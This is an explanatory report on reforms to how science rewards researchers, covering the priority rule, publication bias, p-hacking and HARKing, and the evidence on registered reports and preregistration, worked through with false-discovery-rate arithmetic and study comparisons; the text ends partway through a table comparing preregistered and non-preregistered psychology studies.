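# Reforms to how science rewards researchers, and the evidence on their effects

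## How scientists earn credit and what the reforms would change

Reforms to scientific rewards change the rules by which journals, funders and universities recognise researchers' work. Most respond to the complaint that a new, positive result (one that supports the tested hypothesis) does more for a career than an accurate one. *A Dysfunctional Reward System* (2023), by the Center for Open Science, a US non-profit that promotes several of the reforms, describes a conflict of interest between truth and career advancement. The complaint gained force when teams in psychology, biomedicine, economics and the social sciences began repeating published studies on a large scale. Those projects had success rates of about 30 to 70%, according to *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research* (Dudda, Kormann and colleagues, 2025).

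### Credit and the priority rule

Credit is the recognition researchers get for their work, and it leads to jobs, grants and reputation. Ryan Hill, who studies the incentives behind scientific innovation, told Kellogg Insight (2025) about "credit that I can turn into salary from a university". Under a convention called the priority rule, whoever publishes a finding first gets nearly all the credit for it. Newton and Leibniz fought over who had invented calculus first. Scientists who later confirm a finding get little credit, although *Priority of discovery in the life sciences* points out that nobody can establish priority until others have replicated the discovery and built on it.

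How much the priority rule penalizes scientists who finish second was mostly guesswork until *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measured the penalty in structural biology, where researchers determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals in that field require researchers to deposit each structure in a shared database before publication, and the database keeps it hidden until about when the paper appears. Two teams that deposited the same structure before either had released it were therefore racing without knowing it. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017. The losing paper received 21% fewer citations than the winner, which still left it with 44% of the pair's total. It was also nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. Most of the citation gap came from this difference in journals, so editors impose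 much more of the penalty than readers do. Among papers in the same journal, the gap was only 4%.

That is far from winner-take-all, but these teams had finished the work before they lost. Papers that lost the race before submission to a top journal rarely, if ever, got in. Scientists also think the rule is harsher than it is. The 822 structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed expected a citation penalty of 59%. They put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27%, while the estimate from the database is 3%. Even exaggerated fear of losing can change how people work, and Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2024) links competition for priority in the same field to rushed, lower-quality work.

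Credit also varies with how well known a laboratory is. A well-known laboratory that published before an obscure one received 65% of the citations to the two papers, while an obscure laboratory that published before a well-known one received 46%. Rubin and Schneider (2020) argue in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* that the priority rule can disadvantage marginalised groups because of how news spreads through a scientific community.

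### Journals, funders and employers

Journals give credit by accepting papers, and their editors and reviewers prefer novelty. *Registered Reports* (Nosek and Lakens, 2014) cites evidence that editors and reviewers at psychology journals often recommended against publishing replications, which repeat earlier studies with new data to see whether the findings recur. Funders give credit by awarding grants, which pay for the next study and also count as achievements. Employers use researchers' papers and grants to decide whom to hire.

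Written promotion rules show fairly directly what earns scientists promotion. Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues (2025), in *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, collected 532 policies on promotion to full professor, covering 121 countries. After weighting by each country's number of researchers, they found that 97% of policies considered research outputs, 79% funding, just over 61% the number of publications and 27% citations. Rice, Raffoul and colleagues (2020), in *Academic criteria for promotion and tenure in biomedical sciences faculties*, examined 92 sets of guidelines from universities with biomedical faculties. They found peer-reviewed publications in 95% and grant funding in 67%, but the practices reformers care about were rare. Only one set mentioned data sharing, and none mentioned registering studies. These lists do not show how much weight committees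 give each criterion, but hiring figures also suggest that publications matter. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, cite a count of newly hired cognitive psychologists in Canada, who averaged 10 publications in 2006–2011 and 28 by 2016.

Smaldino and colleagues also point out that a single journal or funder can quickly change its own acceptance policy or award criteria, while hiring norms are set by thousands of departments and change slowly. Most reforms therefore begin with journals and funders, even where the strongest pressure comes from employers.

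### Publication bias, p-hacking and HARKing

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that if there were no real effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. Three things can go wrong when careers depend on passing this threshold.

Publication bias means that a study is more likely to be published if its result is positive. If two teams test the same drug, for example, the team that sees an effect may publish while the team that sees none does not. The second team may be right to think its result would be hard to publish. When Chopra, Haaland and colleagues asked academics to judge studies that differed only in whether the result was significant, the academics rated those with null results as less publishable, less important and of lower quality. Journal editors lowered their ratings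 for null results about as much as PhD students did.

P-hacking means choosing analyses after seeing the data so that a result comes out statistically significant. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used their own experiment to show how this can produce a false result. They played 20 students either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track and asked for their dates of birth. After adjusting for the age of each student's father, they found that the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, with a p-value of 0.040. The data were real and each statistical step was legitimate, but the researchers had left themselves enough choices about what to collect and report to get this result.

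HARKing, short for "hypothesising after the results are known", is presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it had been held beforehand. For example, a researcher might test a teaching method on a whole school, find no effect, notice that the girls improved, and write an introduction predicting that girls would benefit. Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, say that HARKing changes the hypothesis to fit the data, rather than adjusting the data to fit the hypothesis as p-hacking does. The distinction is blurred, since the same subgroup analysis would count as p-hacking if the researcher offered it as support for the method in general. Researchers can do either without being dishonest, because most datasets allow several defensible analyses and people are good at persuading themselves that the one that worked was the right one.

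### A worked example with 1,000 hypotheses

The damage depends on three quantities. The base rate is the share of tested hypotheses that are true. Power is the chance that a study detects an effect that exists. The false positive rate is the chance that a study of a false hypothesis gives a positive result, which is 0.05 when researchers test honestly at the usual threshold.

Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, takes 1,000 hypotheses of which 100 are true. With power of 0.8, studies of the true ones yield 80 positive results. Studies of the 900 false ones yield 45, which is 5% of 900. Of the 125 positive findings, then, 45 are wrong, or 36%. If journals print only positive findings, 36% is also the false discovery rate, the share of published findings that are wrong. In general, for a base rate *b* and a false positive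 rate *a*,

share of positive findings that are wrong = *a*(1 − *b*) / [*a*(1 − *b*) + power × *b*].

P-hacking raises the false positive rate, *a*. If *a* is 0.30, the 900 false hypotheses produce 270 positive results, and the share of positive results that are wrong rises to 77% (270 of 350).

| True hypotheses per 1,000 | Power | False positive rate | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are wrong |
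|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 80 | 270 | 77% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 20 | 45 | 69% |
| 500 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 400 | 25 | 6% |
| 500 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 400 | 150 | 27% |

Simulation provides some basis for the figure of 0.30. Simmons and colleagues generated 15,000 samples containing no real effect and let an imaginary researcher pick between two outcome measures or average them, add ten participants per group if the first test was not significant, and decide afterwards whether to adjust for gender. At least one analysis came out significant in 30.9% of samples. When the researcher could also drop one of three experimental conditions, the rate was 60.7%. Stefan and Schönbrodt put the rate at about 7.5% for a researcher who only swaps one standard test for another, and at roughly 40% for one who tries ten unrelated outcome measures. A rate of 0.30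 across a whole field would therefore mean that determined p-hacking was routine. In *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, Head, Holman and colleagues (2015) searched the text of published papers and found signs of p-hacking throughout science, but judged its effect weak compared with the real effects under study.

The base rate, the share of tested hypotheses that are true, is the least certain of these numbers. Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015), in *A counterview of 'An investigation of the false discovery rate'*, call 10% "wholly unrealistic", but admit that they know the true figure no better than Colquhoun. If half of all tested hypotheses were true, only 6% of positive findings would be wrong. Colquhoun sees no reason to assume so high a rate. The 6% also combines strong results with marginal ones. In *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra* (2015), Colquhoun estimates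 that a single result with p = 0.047 has a 26% or greater risk of being wrong, on reasonable assumptions. The 36% and the 77% are best read as illustrations of how the quantities interact, and a smaller share of positive findings will be wrong in fields that test hypotheses more likely to be true.

In this example, publication bias hides the 875 negative results, 855 of them correct, but does not change the 45 false positives. Other teams may then test the 855 ideas again without knowing that they have already failed, and a second round at a false positive rate of 0.05 would add about 43 new false findings to the literature.

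### The reforms and the views behind them

Each reform would give credit for something that currently earns little or none.

| Reform | Who must act | What would earn credit | Problem it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered reports: a journal reviews and provisionally accepts an article before the results are known | Journals | A good question and a sound plan, whatever the result | Publication bias, p-hacking, HARKing |
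| Preregistration: a time-stamped public record of hypotheses and analysis plan, made before the data are seen | Journals and funders, by asking for it; employers, by counting it | Committing to a plan in advance | P-hacking, HARKing |
| Rewards for replication | Funders, to pay for it; journals, to print it | Checking someone else's finding | False positives that nobody tests again |
| Open-data badges and requirements | Journals and funders | Data and code that others can use | Errors and p-hacking that readers cannot see |
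| Partial randomisation: a lottery among grant applications that have passed a quality threshold | Funders | Passing the threshold, with no bonus for prestige or polish above it | Unreliable ranking, bias, time lost on applications |
| Narrative CVs, in which researchers describe their contributions in prose, and limits on how many papers count | Employers and funders | Mentoring, software, data and a few good papers | Pressure to publish in quantity |

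People disagree about what science should reward. Supporters of registered reports would reward the plan rather than the result, because researchers can control how good a study is but not how it turns out. Supporters of replication would reward checking, since an error that nobody looks for stays in the literature. Advocates of open data would reward sharing data so that readers can judge the evidence themselves. Those who favour lotteries and narrative CVs want funders and employers to stop ranking proposals and people so finely. They can point to the many studies, cited by Smaldino and colleagues, in which reviewers of the same work agreed poorly. Defenders of the existing system would keep rewarding priority because they think it draws effort to open problems and gets results out quickly.

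Many reformers hold more than one of these views. For example, the 2014 journal issue that Nosek and Lakens edited consisted of 15 articles reporting replications. Before the data came in, the editors had promised to publish the articles, and every article carried a badge for open data.

### What counts as evidence

Dudda and colleagues searched for every study up to August 2023 that tested a way of making research more reproducible, and found 105. Only 15 measured whether results held up when someone reanalysed the data or repeated the work. The other 90 measured a stand-in, such as whether authors shared data or reported their methods fully. Journals or publishers introduced the change being tested in 63 studies, while universities or other institutions did so in only four, so researchers have rarely tested reforms by the employers who decide on jobs and promotions.

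Much of this evidence suffers from selection effects, which are differences caused by who chooses a reform, or for which projects, rather than by the reform itself. The 1,000 hypotheses show how misleading these effects can be. Suppose a journal prints every result, and 35% of its ordinary papers report positive findings, compared with 12.5% of papers in a new format. The new format may have stopped p-hacking. If 100 of the 1,000 hypotheses are true, lowering the false positive rate from 0.30 to 0.05 cuts the positives from 350 to 125. But the same gap appears without any p-hacking if authors use the new format for long shots, of which 10% are true, and the ordinary one for safer ideas, of which 40% are true. The safer ideas give 320 true positives and 30 false ones, again 350 in total. We can't tell from the share of positive results which explanation is right, even though 77% of the ordinary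 positive findings are wrong under the first and only 9% under the second.

Randomised trials deal with selection bias by assigning authors, reviewers or papers to the reform at random. Dudda and colleagues found six such trials. They tend to test small changes over short periods, often on volunteers. A trial on a few hundred authors also cannot show what happens once everyone competes for jobs under the new rule.

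Matched studies compare papers or people under a reform with similar ones outside it. They can match only on what someone recorded, such as topic, year or seniority, and not on an author's private hunch that a hypothesis will fail. Hill and Stein faced the same difficulty with their races, since better laboratories might both win more often and attract more citations anyway. They checked whether the teams' known characteristics predicted the winner, found the outcome highly unpredictable, and adjusted for the remaining differences. Many comparisons of reforms do less to address this problem. Dudda and colleagues counted 27 that compared groups at a single point in time, a design they say rules out any causal conclusion.

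Twenty-one studies were before-and-after comparisons, which follow the same journal or funder across a change of policy. This removes fixed differences between institutions, but it doesn't rule out the effects of other changes over the same period. A journal that starts requesting open data, for example, has often just appointed a reforming editor or begun to attract more cautious authors. Another 25 studies had no measurement from before the change.

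Formal models can show how an entire research community might change over many academic generations, which no trial could do. Smaldino and colleagues, for example, simulate a community in which laboratories that publish a lot pass on their methods. But such models simplify research. In theirs, every hypothesis is strictly true or false, and a laboratory's false positive rate is the only measure of its rigour. A model of this kind can show that a reform would work under stated conditions, but finding out whether those conditions hold requires data from real laboratories.

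## Registered reports: accepting a study before its results are known

In ordinary peer review, reviewers can see a study's results and may mark it down for a null one. With registered reports, journals decide whether to accept a study before it has results, so reviewers can't favor one result over another.

### From plan to published article

Authors first submit a Stage 1 manuscript, roughly the first half of a paper. TU Delft's *Registered Reports Guidelines* call for the research question and its background, the hypotheses, the experimental procedures, the planned analyses, any pilot data, and a calculation showing that the sample is large enough to detect the expected effect. Reviewers judge whether the question matters and whether the method could answer it. They can ask for a larger sample or another control group while the study can still be changed.

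If the plan satisfies them, the editor grants in-principle acceptance, a promise to publish the finished article whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan. The authors then collect their data. They may make only minor changes to the protocol, and only with the editor's approval, according to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025), a guide for neuropsychologists.

At Stage 2, the authors add results and a discussion to the approved introduction and methods, and submit the complete article. The US National Science Foundation's *Randomized Control Trial of the Registered Reports Publishing Format* (2022), the public record of a grant to test the format, says Stage 2 reviewers check whether the authors kept their commitments, separated planned from unplanned analyses, and interpreted the results accurately. A null or uninteresting result is not grounds for rejection.

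Authors may still explore their data if they label the analyses as exploratory. If the study of the teaching method that seemed to help only girls had been a registered report, its main result would still be that the method had no effect on the school as a whole. The girls' improvement would go in a section for exploratory analyses. Nosek and Lakens explain that p-values lose their usual meaning in this section because readers can't tell how many other patterns the researcher might have picked out. Other researchers could treat the improvement as a hypothesis and test it properly.

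The format depends on editors holding authors to their plans. When two samples for their 2014 journal issue fell far short of the plan, Nosek and Lakens required more data before accepting the articles. Other editors may be less strict. The Transmitter's *Null and noteworthy* describes a count in which only 15 of 92 published papers from preregistered studies and registered reports fully kept to their plans.

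### The case for deciding early

Chris Chambers, the psychologist who brought the format to the journal *Cortex*, wants to make results a "dead currency" in judging quality, as he put it in a talk on replication (Chambers, 2020). Suppose an author's main test gives p = 0.08, and leaving out three unusual participants would lower it to 0.04. Under ordinary review, leaving them out might determine whether the paper appears in a good journal or is never published. After in-principle acceptance, the journal has already promised to publish the paper even if the result is null, and reviewers could see that leaving the participants out departed from the plan. HARKing becomes pointless too, because the journal has the original hypotheses on file.

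Nosek and Lakens argue that the format also improves reviewers' incentives. A reviewer who dislikes a result can easily find fault with the method that produced it, which they call "CARKing", for critiquing after the results are known. A reviewer who sees only a plan doesn't know which side the result will support, and so has a reason to ask for a fair test. For the 2014 issue, Nosek and Lakens invited the original researchers to review the replication plans. These researchers could have protected their findings by insisting on many special conditions, but each condition would have narrowed the original claim, and an effect that appears only under one laboratory's exact conditions is not very interesting.

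Early review also reduces the work lost to rejection, because researchers are turned down after writing a proposal rather than, as in ordinary review, after doing the study. Nosek and Lakens received 36 short proposals, invited 24 full ones and accepted 14.

Researchers may still want a positive result after in-principle acceptance. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, a doctoral thesis at Cardiff University, found that both registered reports and ordinary papers received more citations when they had more positive findings. Researchers may also have a theory to defend. The format mostly prevents them from acting on these motives, but they could still withdraw a study if its results disappointed them, so some journals keep a record of withdrawn studies.

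### From parapsychology to *Cortex*

The idea is much older than the name "registered reports". The psychologist Michael Mahoney found in the 1970s that results swayed reviewers too easily. *Pre-registration and Registered Reports*, a textbook chapter, quotes his recommendation that journals publish well-designed studies of important questions "regardless of their results". Mainstream journals did not adopt it, but a small journal on psychic powers was already trying something similar.

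Martin Johnson, a professor of parapsychology at Utrecht, proposed in 1974 that experimenters should write most of the paper and get an editor's promise to publish it before starting the experiment. The next year, he and a colleague, Sybo Schouten, launched the *European Journal of Parapsychology* and made this its preferred policy. The journal published both registered and conventional papers until the early 1990s, and Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot compared the two in *Registered reports: an early example and analysis* (2019). An assistant removed the page showing which papers had gone through early review, and two of the researchers then counted how many formal hypotheses each paper tested and how many had statistically significant support. In the 25 registered papers, 11 of 131 tests (8.4%) were significant, compared with 66 of 232 (28.4%) in the 35 others.

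Parapsychology is a useful test case because most scientists believe that all its hypotheses are false. If they are right, about 5% of honest tests should be significant by chance. That would be about 7 of the 131 registered tests, not far from the actual 11, and about 12 of the 232 others, where the actual number was 66. The difference between the groups also could not be due to registered papers testing less plausible hypotheses, since the hypotheses in both groups would all be false.

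Wiseman and colleagues call their evidence circumstantial, and something other than the promise of publication could have produced the gap. The gap did not depend on when the experiments appeared or on whether they tested telepathy-like abilities or the mind's influence on physical objects. But researchers chose whether to submit a plan, and those who did may have run tighter experiments, with fewer chances for a participant to glimpse the hidden card. The journal had no second round of review and, as far as Wiseman and colleagues know, kept none of the original plans, so nobody can check whether researchers followed them.

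Chambers joined the editorial board of *Cortex* in 2012 and proposed the modern format, which the journal adopted in 2013. More than 300 journals now offer it. *Opening the Door to Registered Reports*, a census of 278 journals that adopted the format by 2020, found that most were in psychology. A journal typically took about a year to publish its first registered report, and many had not yet published any.

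### How often the hypothesis turns out to be right

If the format works, registered reports should contain fewer positive results than standard papers. Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 standard papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the standard papers.

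A success rate of 96% is hard to believe even without the comparison. For a base rate *b* and a false positive rate *a*,

share of results that are positive = power × *b* + *a* × (1 − *b*).

With power of 0.8, a team that tested only true hypotheses would get positive results 80% of the time. Testing some false hypotheses could only lower that figure. So at this power, honest researchers whose results were all published could not get positive results 96% of the time. Even if their studies never missed a real effect, about 96% of their hypotheses would have to be true for them to reach that rate.

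The figure for registered reports needs no such luck. Putting 0.44 on the left, with power of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.05, gives

0.44 = 0.8*b* + 0.05(1 − *b*), so *b* = 0.39 / 0.75 = 0.52.

Of 1,000 hypotheses, 520 would then be true. Studies of the true hypotheses would give 416 positive results and studies of the 480 false ones would give 24, so about 5% of the 440 positive results would be wrong. These figures depend on the studies' statistical power, which nobody knows exactly. If the real power were 0.5, 87% of the hypotheses would have to be true.

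The same 1,000 studies show how strong the selection in the standard literature might be. They produce 440 positive results and 560 negative ones. If publication bias alone raised the share of positive results from 44% to 96%, journals would have to print every positive result and only about 18 of the negative ones, leaving 97% of the negative results unpublished. P-hacking would lower that percentage only slightly. If it raised the false positive rate to 0.30, there would be 560 positive results and 440 negative ones, and about 95% of the negative ones would still have to go unpublished.

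Scheel and colleagues' sampling probably exaggerates the contrast. They found their standard papers by searching for variants of the phrase "test the hypothesis", and did not match them to the registered reports by journal or topic. O'Mahony matched each of 170 registered reports in psychology, health and related fields to two ordinary papers from the same journal and period, and as closely as possible on topic, design and the people studied. After papers with no identifiable hypothesis were dropped, the average registered report had at least partial support for 46% of its hypotheses, compared with 78% for the average ordinary paper. This gap of 32 percentage points is smaller than the 52 that Scheel and colleagues found, although part of the difference may arise because O'Mahony counted every hypothesis and gave credit for partial support.

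Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*, found a smaller gap in sport and exercise science. Their study, itself a registered report, compared ten registered reports with 59 ordinary articles from the same journals and years. Results supported the first hypothesis in 70% of the registered reports and 86% of the ordinary articles, a difference that was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.095). Across all hypotheses, the rates were 54% and 79%, a significant difference. With only ten registered reports, a different result in one would change the 70% figure by ten points, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the earlier findings than for their size.

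The table applies the formula to each comparison, with power of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.05.

| Comparison | Positive in registered reports | Positive in other papers | Base rate needed for registered reports | Base rate needed for other papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parapsychology, all tests (Wiseman and colleagues) | 8.4% | 28.4% | 5% | 31% |
| Psychology, first hypothesis (Scheel and colleagues) | 44% | 96% | 52% | Impossible |
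| Psychology and health, average per paper (O'Mahony) | 46% | 78% | 55% | 97% |
| Sport science, first hypothesis (Tsai and colleagues) | 70% | 86% | 87% | Impossible |
| Sport science, all hypotheses (Tsai and colleagues) | 54% | 79% | 65% | 99% |

These base rates are rough, because a hypothesis can be counted as "supported" without passing a clean test. But if the ordinary papers were an accurate record, almost every hypothesis that psychologists and sport scientists test would have to be true, as would nearly a third of hypotheses about psychic powers.

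### Riskier ideas, replications and careful authors

Ordinary papers report too many positive results. Selection effects could also explain why registered reports have fewer, so the gap does not prove that registered reports fix the problem.

Registered reports may test riskier hypotheses than ordinary papers, because a promise of publication matters more to authors who doubt their study will succeed. Reviewers may also prefer plans whose outcome is hard to guess. With power of 0.8, however, differences in the share of hypotheses that are true can explain at most 36 of the 52 points that Scheel and colleagues found, because even a literature that tested only true hypotheses would reach just 80%. In O'Mahony's comparison they could explain the whole gap, but only if 97% of the hypotheses in ordinary papers were true. Replications of ordinary findings would then succeed about 80% of the time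 at the same power. Ellis (2022), in *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, lists six large replication projects. In five of them, between 36% and 62% of replications gave a significant result in the original direction, and only the smallest, with 15 effects, reached 80%. Riskier hypotheses may well explain part of the gap, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

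Replications are a harder problem for the format's supporters. The 2014 issue contained only replications, and registered reports remain one of the few ways to get a replication published. The two larger psychology projects in Ellis's list had success rates of 36% and 54%, so a set of registered replications could easily have 44% positive results. This would still be evidence against the ordinary literature, which published the findings that failed to replicate. But the more replications a sample of registered reports contains, the less we can learn from its success rate about how the format affects new research.

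The format may also attract careful authors, who would have avoided p-hacking anyway. Ordinary preregistration also appeals to careful people but does not promise publication, so if care were enough, it should show a similar drop in positive results. *Preregistration in practice*, a comparison of psychology studies, found no lower share of positive results among preregistered ones. This suggests that the promise of publication matters, although replications and long shots could again explain the difference between registered reports and preregistered studies.

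Courtney Soderberg and colleagues (2021) dealt with differences between authors more directly. They compared 29 published registered reports with 57 other papers from the same lead authors and from the same journals at around the same time. They hid some of the signs of which papers were registered reports and asked 353 researchers to rate the papers on 19 criteria. The registered reports had higher average ratings on all 19. The difference was large for rigour of methods and overall quality, but for novelty and creativity it was small enough to be due to chance. Researchers who had doubts about the format gave the same pattern of ratings.

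The raters saw no sign that needing approval in advance leads authors to propose safe and boring studies, a common worry, though a study of 29 registered reports could miss a modest loss of originality. Comparing papers by the same author makes it less likely that the gain in rigour comes only from better researchers choosing the format, but those researchers may still have saved their best-planned projects for it. Expert ratings also measure how sound a study looks, not whether its findings hold up. In the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor*, Soderberg calls the evidence preliminary and describes the matching as the best available "short of conducting a randomized trial".

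### The randomised trials

The National Science Foundation gave the Center for Open Science money for such a trial in September 2022. The award, number 2152424, grew from $207,784 to $750,000 and was due to end on 31 August 2026. The original plan was to work with journals. The center's *Measuring the Impact of Registered Reports* instead describes a trial that uses demand for a dataset, the Global Flourishing Study, which follows about 240,000 people in 22 countries.

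Each year's data become public a year after their first release. Researchers who want them sooner must submit either a preregistration or a Stage 1 registered report, and those who joined the trial agreed to be assigned one at random. Those assigned to registered reports also send their plan to a journal of their choice. All participants answer a survey about their project's progress every three months until the project ends. Since both groups write a plan, comparing them should show what journal review and the promise of publication add. The observational studies could not separate these effects from those of authors' choices.

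The design has weaknesses. Participants are volunteers who were willing to use either route, and they all analyse the same survey data, so the findings may not apply to laboratory work. Those assigned to registered reports need only make a serious attempt and may then give up. If many do, the trial will be better evidence of how practical the format is than of its effect on results. They can also get the data before a journal has accepted their plan, although the Center advises them to check the journal's rules first. No results appear to have been published by early December 2026, three months after the award's end date.

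The same award pays for a second experiment, which tests a more limited commitment by journals. When reviewers of an ordinary paper ask for new data or analyses, authors are again tempted to find a result that will satisfy the reviewers. Under a policy called Registered Revisions, authors first submit a plan for the extra work, and the journal accepts the paper in principle if it approves the plan. The Center for Open Science's *The Registered Revisions Project* randomly assigns papers to this policy or the usual process. Its main outcome is the time from submission to final decision, and it also records how often authors report null results.

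A pilot with seven journals had randomised 24 manuscripts by the end of May 2025, and five of these had reached a final decision. This showed that journals could run the experiment, but not whether the policy works. The Center is now recruiting more journals. In *Assessing the effects of a precommitment policy applied during peer review*, Haber, Errington and colleagues (2024) explain that such evidence is scarce because journals are attached to their existing procedures, the logistics and ethics are difficult, and a convincing trial needs many papers.

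### Delay, rigid plans and exploratory work

The most practical objection is that researchers cannot start collecting data until Stage 1 review is finished, which often takes several months. This is a serious problem for someone on a one-year contract or with a grant that has to be spent by a deadline. In clinical research, a journal and an ethics committee may each demand changes to a protocol that the other has already approved.

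Supporters reply that researchers get some of the time back later, because they don't have to submit a finished paper to one journal after another. The Center for Open Science says it lacks strong evidence for this and hopes to get some from its trial. O'Mahony found few differences in seniority or country between researchers who publish registered reports and those who publish ordinary papers, so the wait does not seem to shut out junior researchers as a group. But we can't tell from published papers how many people considered the format and decided they had no time for it. Some journals offer a compromise in which reviewers judge a finished study with the results hidden. This avoids the wait, but reviewers can no longer improve the design, and the researchers may already have p-hacked.

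Plans can also fail once work begins. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, describe an attempt to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers, with reviewers approving each protocol in advance. Only 87 experiments reached a published protocol, and the team completed 50. Once laboratory work started, 67% of the approved protocols needed changes, and the team could make only 41% of those changes. Much of the difficulty arose because none of the original papers described its methods fully enough for another team to repeat them. Still, the experience suggests that expert review doesn't guarantee that a protocol will work in the laboratory. Pilot experiments help, and editors can approve amendments, but a laboratory that redesigns its experiment every week would spend much of its time seeking approval.

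Editors worry that they may commit to publishing a study that turns out to be uninformative. The *Journal of Consumer Research* warns in its JCR Registered Report Guidelines (2026) that this would conflict with its mission. It therefore asks authors to show in advance that the paper will be worth reading, but acknowledges that this is hard to do or to judge before the results are known.

High power is part of the answer. Suppose again that 52% of hypotheses are true. If studies have power of 0.8, about 19% of negative results will come from studies that missed a real effect. At power of 0.2 the figure is 48%, and readers learn almost nothing from a negative result. Journals that require large samples at Stage 1 are making sure that the study will be worth publishing whatever the result.

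Registered reports are least useful when researchers don't yet have a hypothesis. Someone mapping an unfamiliar disease or looking for patterns in a new dataset has no prediction to register, and inventing one to satisfy a journal would be a pretence. Supporters mostly accept this, but point out that authors can still add unplanned analyses and that nearly all journals offer registered reports alongside ordinary articles. The census found that many adopting journals gave no concrete information about exploratory analysis, which could deter authors who expect to need it. Journals that did have a policy usually allowed it with some restrictions. The limitation would matter more if employers came to respect only registered reports, because exploratory researchers would then lose credit for work the format was never meant to cover.

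Anthony, Tisseaux and Naudet found that few journals use registered reports for randomised clinical trials, even though the format should suit trials, which test a stated hypothesis under a fixed protocol and produce results that doctors act on. All the examples they identified came from a single group of journals, and some lacked basic features of the format. Trial teams already need approval from funders, ethics committees and sometimes regulators, and a registered report adds a journal's review before they can enrol patients.

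## Preregistration: recording the plan without a promise of publication

Few clinical trials are registered reports, but most trial teams have to record their plans. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry of trials. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reports that many major medical journals made advance registration a condition of publication shortly after 2001. An entry gives the trial's purpose, its design, who can take part, the primary outcome used to judge whether the treatment worked, and the secondary outcomes. A team testing a heart drug might measure deaths, heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and the narrowing of an artery. If the five measures were unrelated and the drug did nothing, there would be a 23% chance of a significant difference on at least one of them, and a team that chose its primary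 outcome afterwards could report that one.

Preregistration works the same way outside medicine, and readers can later compare the registered plan with the paper. Journals have to change much less than they do for registered reports. Nobody has to review the plan, and editors still decide after seeing the results, so they can reject a null result even if the study followed its plan perfectly. Preregistration therefore does little to reduce publication bias, although a registry at least shows that an unpublished study was planned. It also changes what earns credit less than registered reports do. Researchers still need a positive result, although it may be more convincing if they predicted it in public.

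### Registrations and full analysis plans

Preregistrations vary a great deal in detail. The American Economic Association has run a registry for randomised trials since 2013. Its entries typically list items such as the primary outcomes and the method of randomisation, and researchers can choose whether to attach a document setting out their analysis. This document is called a pre-analysis plan. A complete one would fix the statistical models, the exact outcome variables, the rules for cleaning the data and anything else that could affect significance, according to Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*

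In the teaching-method example, a basic registration might give the primary outcome as "test scores". The researcher could still choose which of two tests to use, whether to drop pupils who missed half the lessons, whether to adjust for last year's marks, and whether to count pupils who changed schools. Those four choices allow 16 analyses consistent with the registration, while a full plan would allow one.

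Full plans take time to write, especially in economics, where a trial may have many hypotheses and outcomes. This burden is heaviest for junior researchers and others without assistants. Plans can also fail because participants drop out, too few people take up the treatment, or better data become available. Researchers who have only preregistered can change their plan without an editor's permission, as long as they tell readers what they changed. This makes preregistration more practical than a registered report for unpredictable work, but also makes the plan easier to ignore.

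### Heart-disease trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin examined 55 large trials, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, that tested drugs or dietary supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

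Publication bias probably had little to do with the fall, because most of the institute's large trials get published whatever their results. The later trials' other results suggest that the rate fell because researchers could no longer choose the main outcome afterwards. Twelve of the 25 trials had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure that was not the primary outcome. If their teams could have made that choice, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) might have reported a success, which is close to the rate before 2000.

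However, many other things changed around 2000. Because all the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of those other changes. Ordinary heart care improved, so new treatments had less to add. Outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier trials, while the institute was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later ones and may have chosen questions with less certain answers. Kaplan and Irvin say their design does not support a causal conclusion.

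They also counted a trial as registered if its entry came before publication, even if the trial had started years earlier. Twelve of the 25 later trials first received funding before the 1997 law existed, so their teams could not have used the registry when they began, although they may have fixed their outcomes in private protocols. Brodeur and colleagues cite an unpublished study by Fang and Humphreys (2015) that found no sign that medical journals' registration rules had changed the pattern of p-values near the significance threshold.

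### 193 pairs of psychology studies

Van den Akker and colleagues made a closer comparison in *Preregistration in practice*. They paired each of 193 preregistered psychology studies that had earned a badge or a $1,000 prize for preregistering with a non-preregistered study from the same year that cited many of the same works. They left out registered reports so that a journal's promise to publish could not explain any difference.

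| Measure | Preregistered | Not preregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Positive results, average per study | 69% | 68% |
| Average effect size, as a correlation | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Misreported p-values that changed a conclusion | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Studies that used a power analysis to set their sample size | 55% | 23% |
| Median sample size | 216 | 116 |
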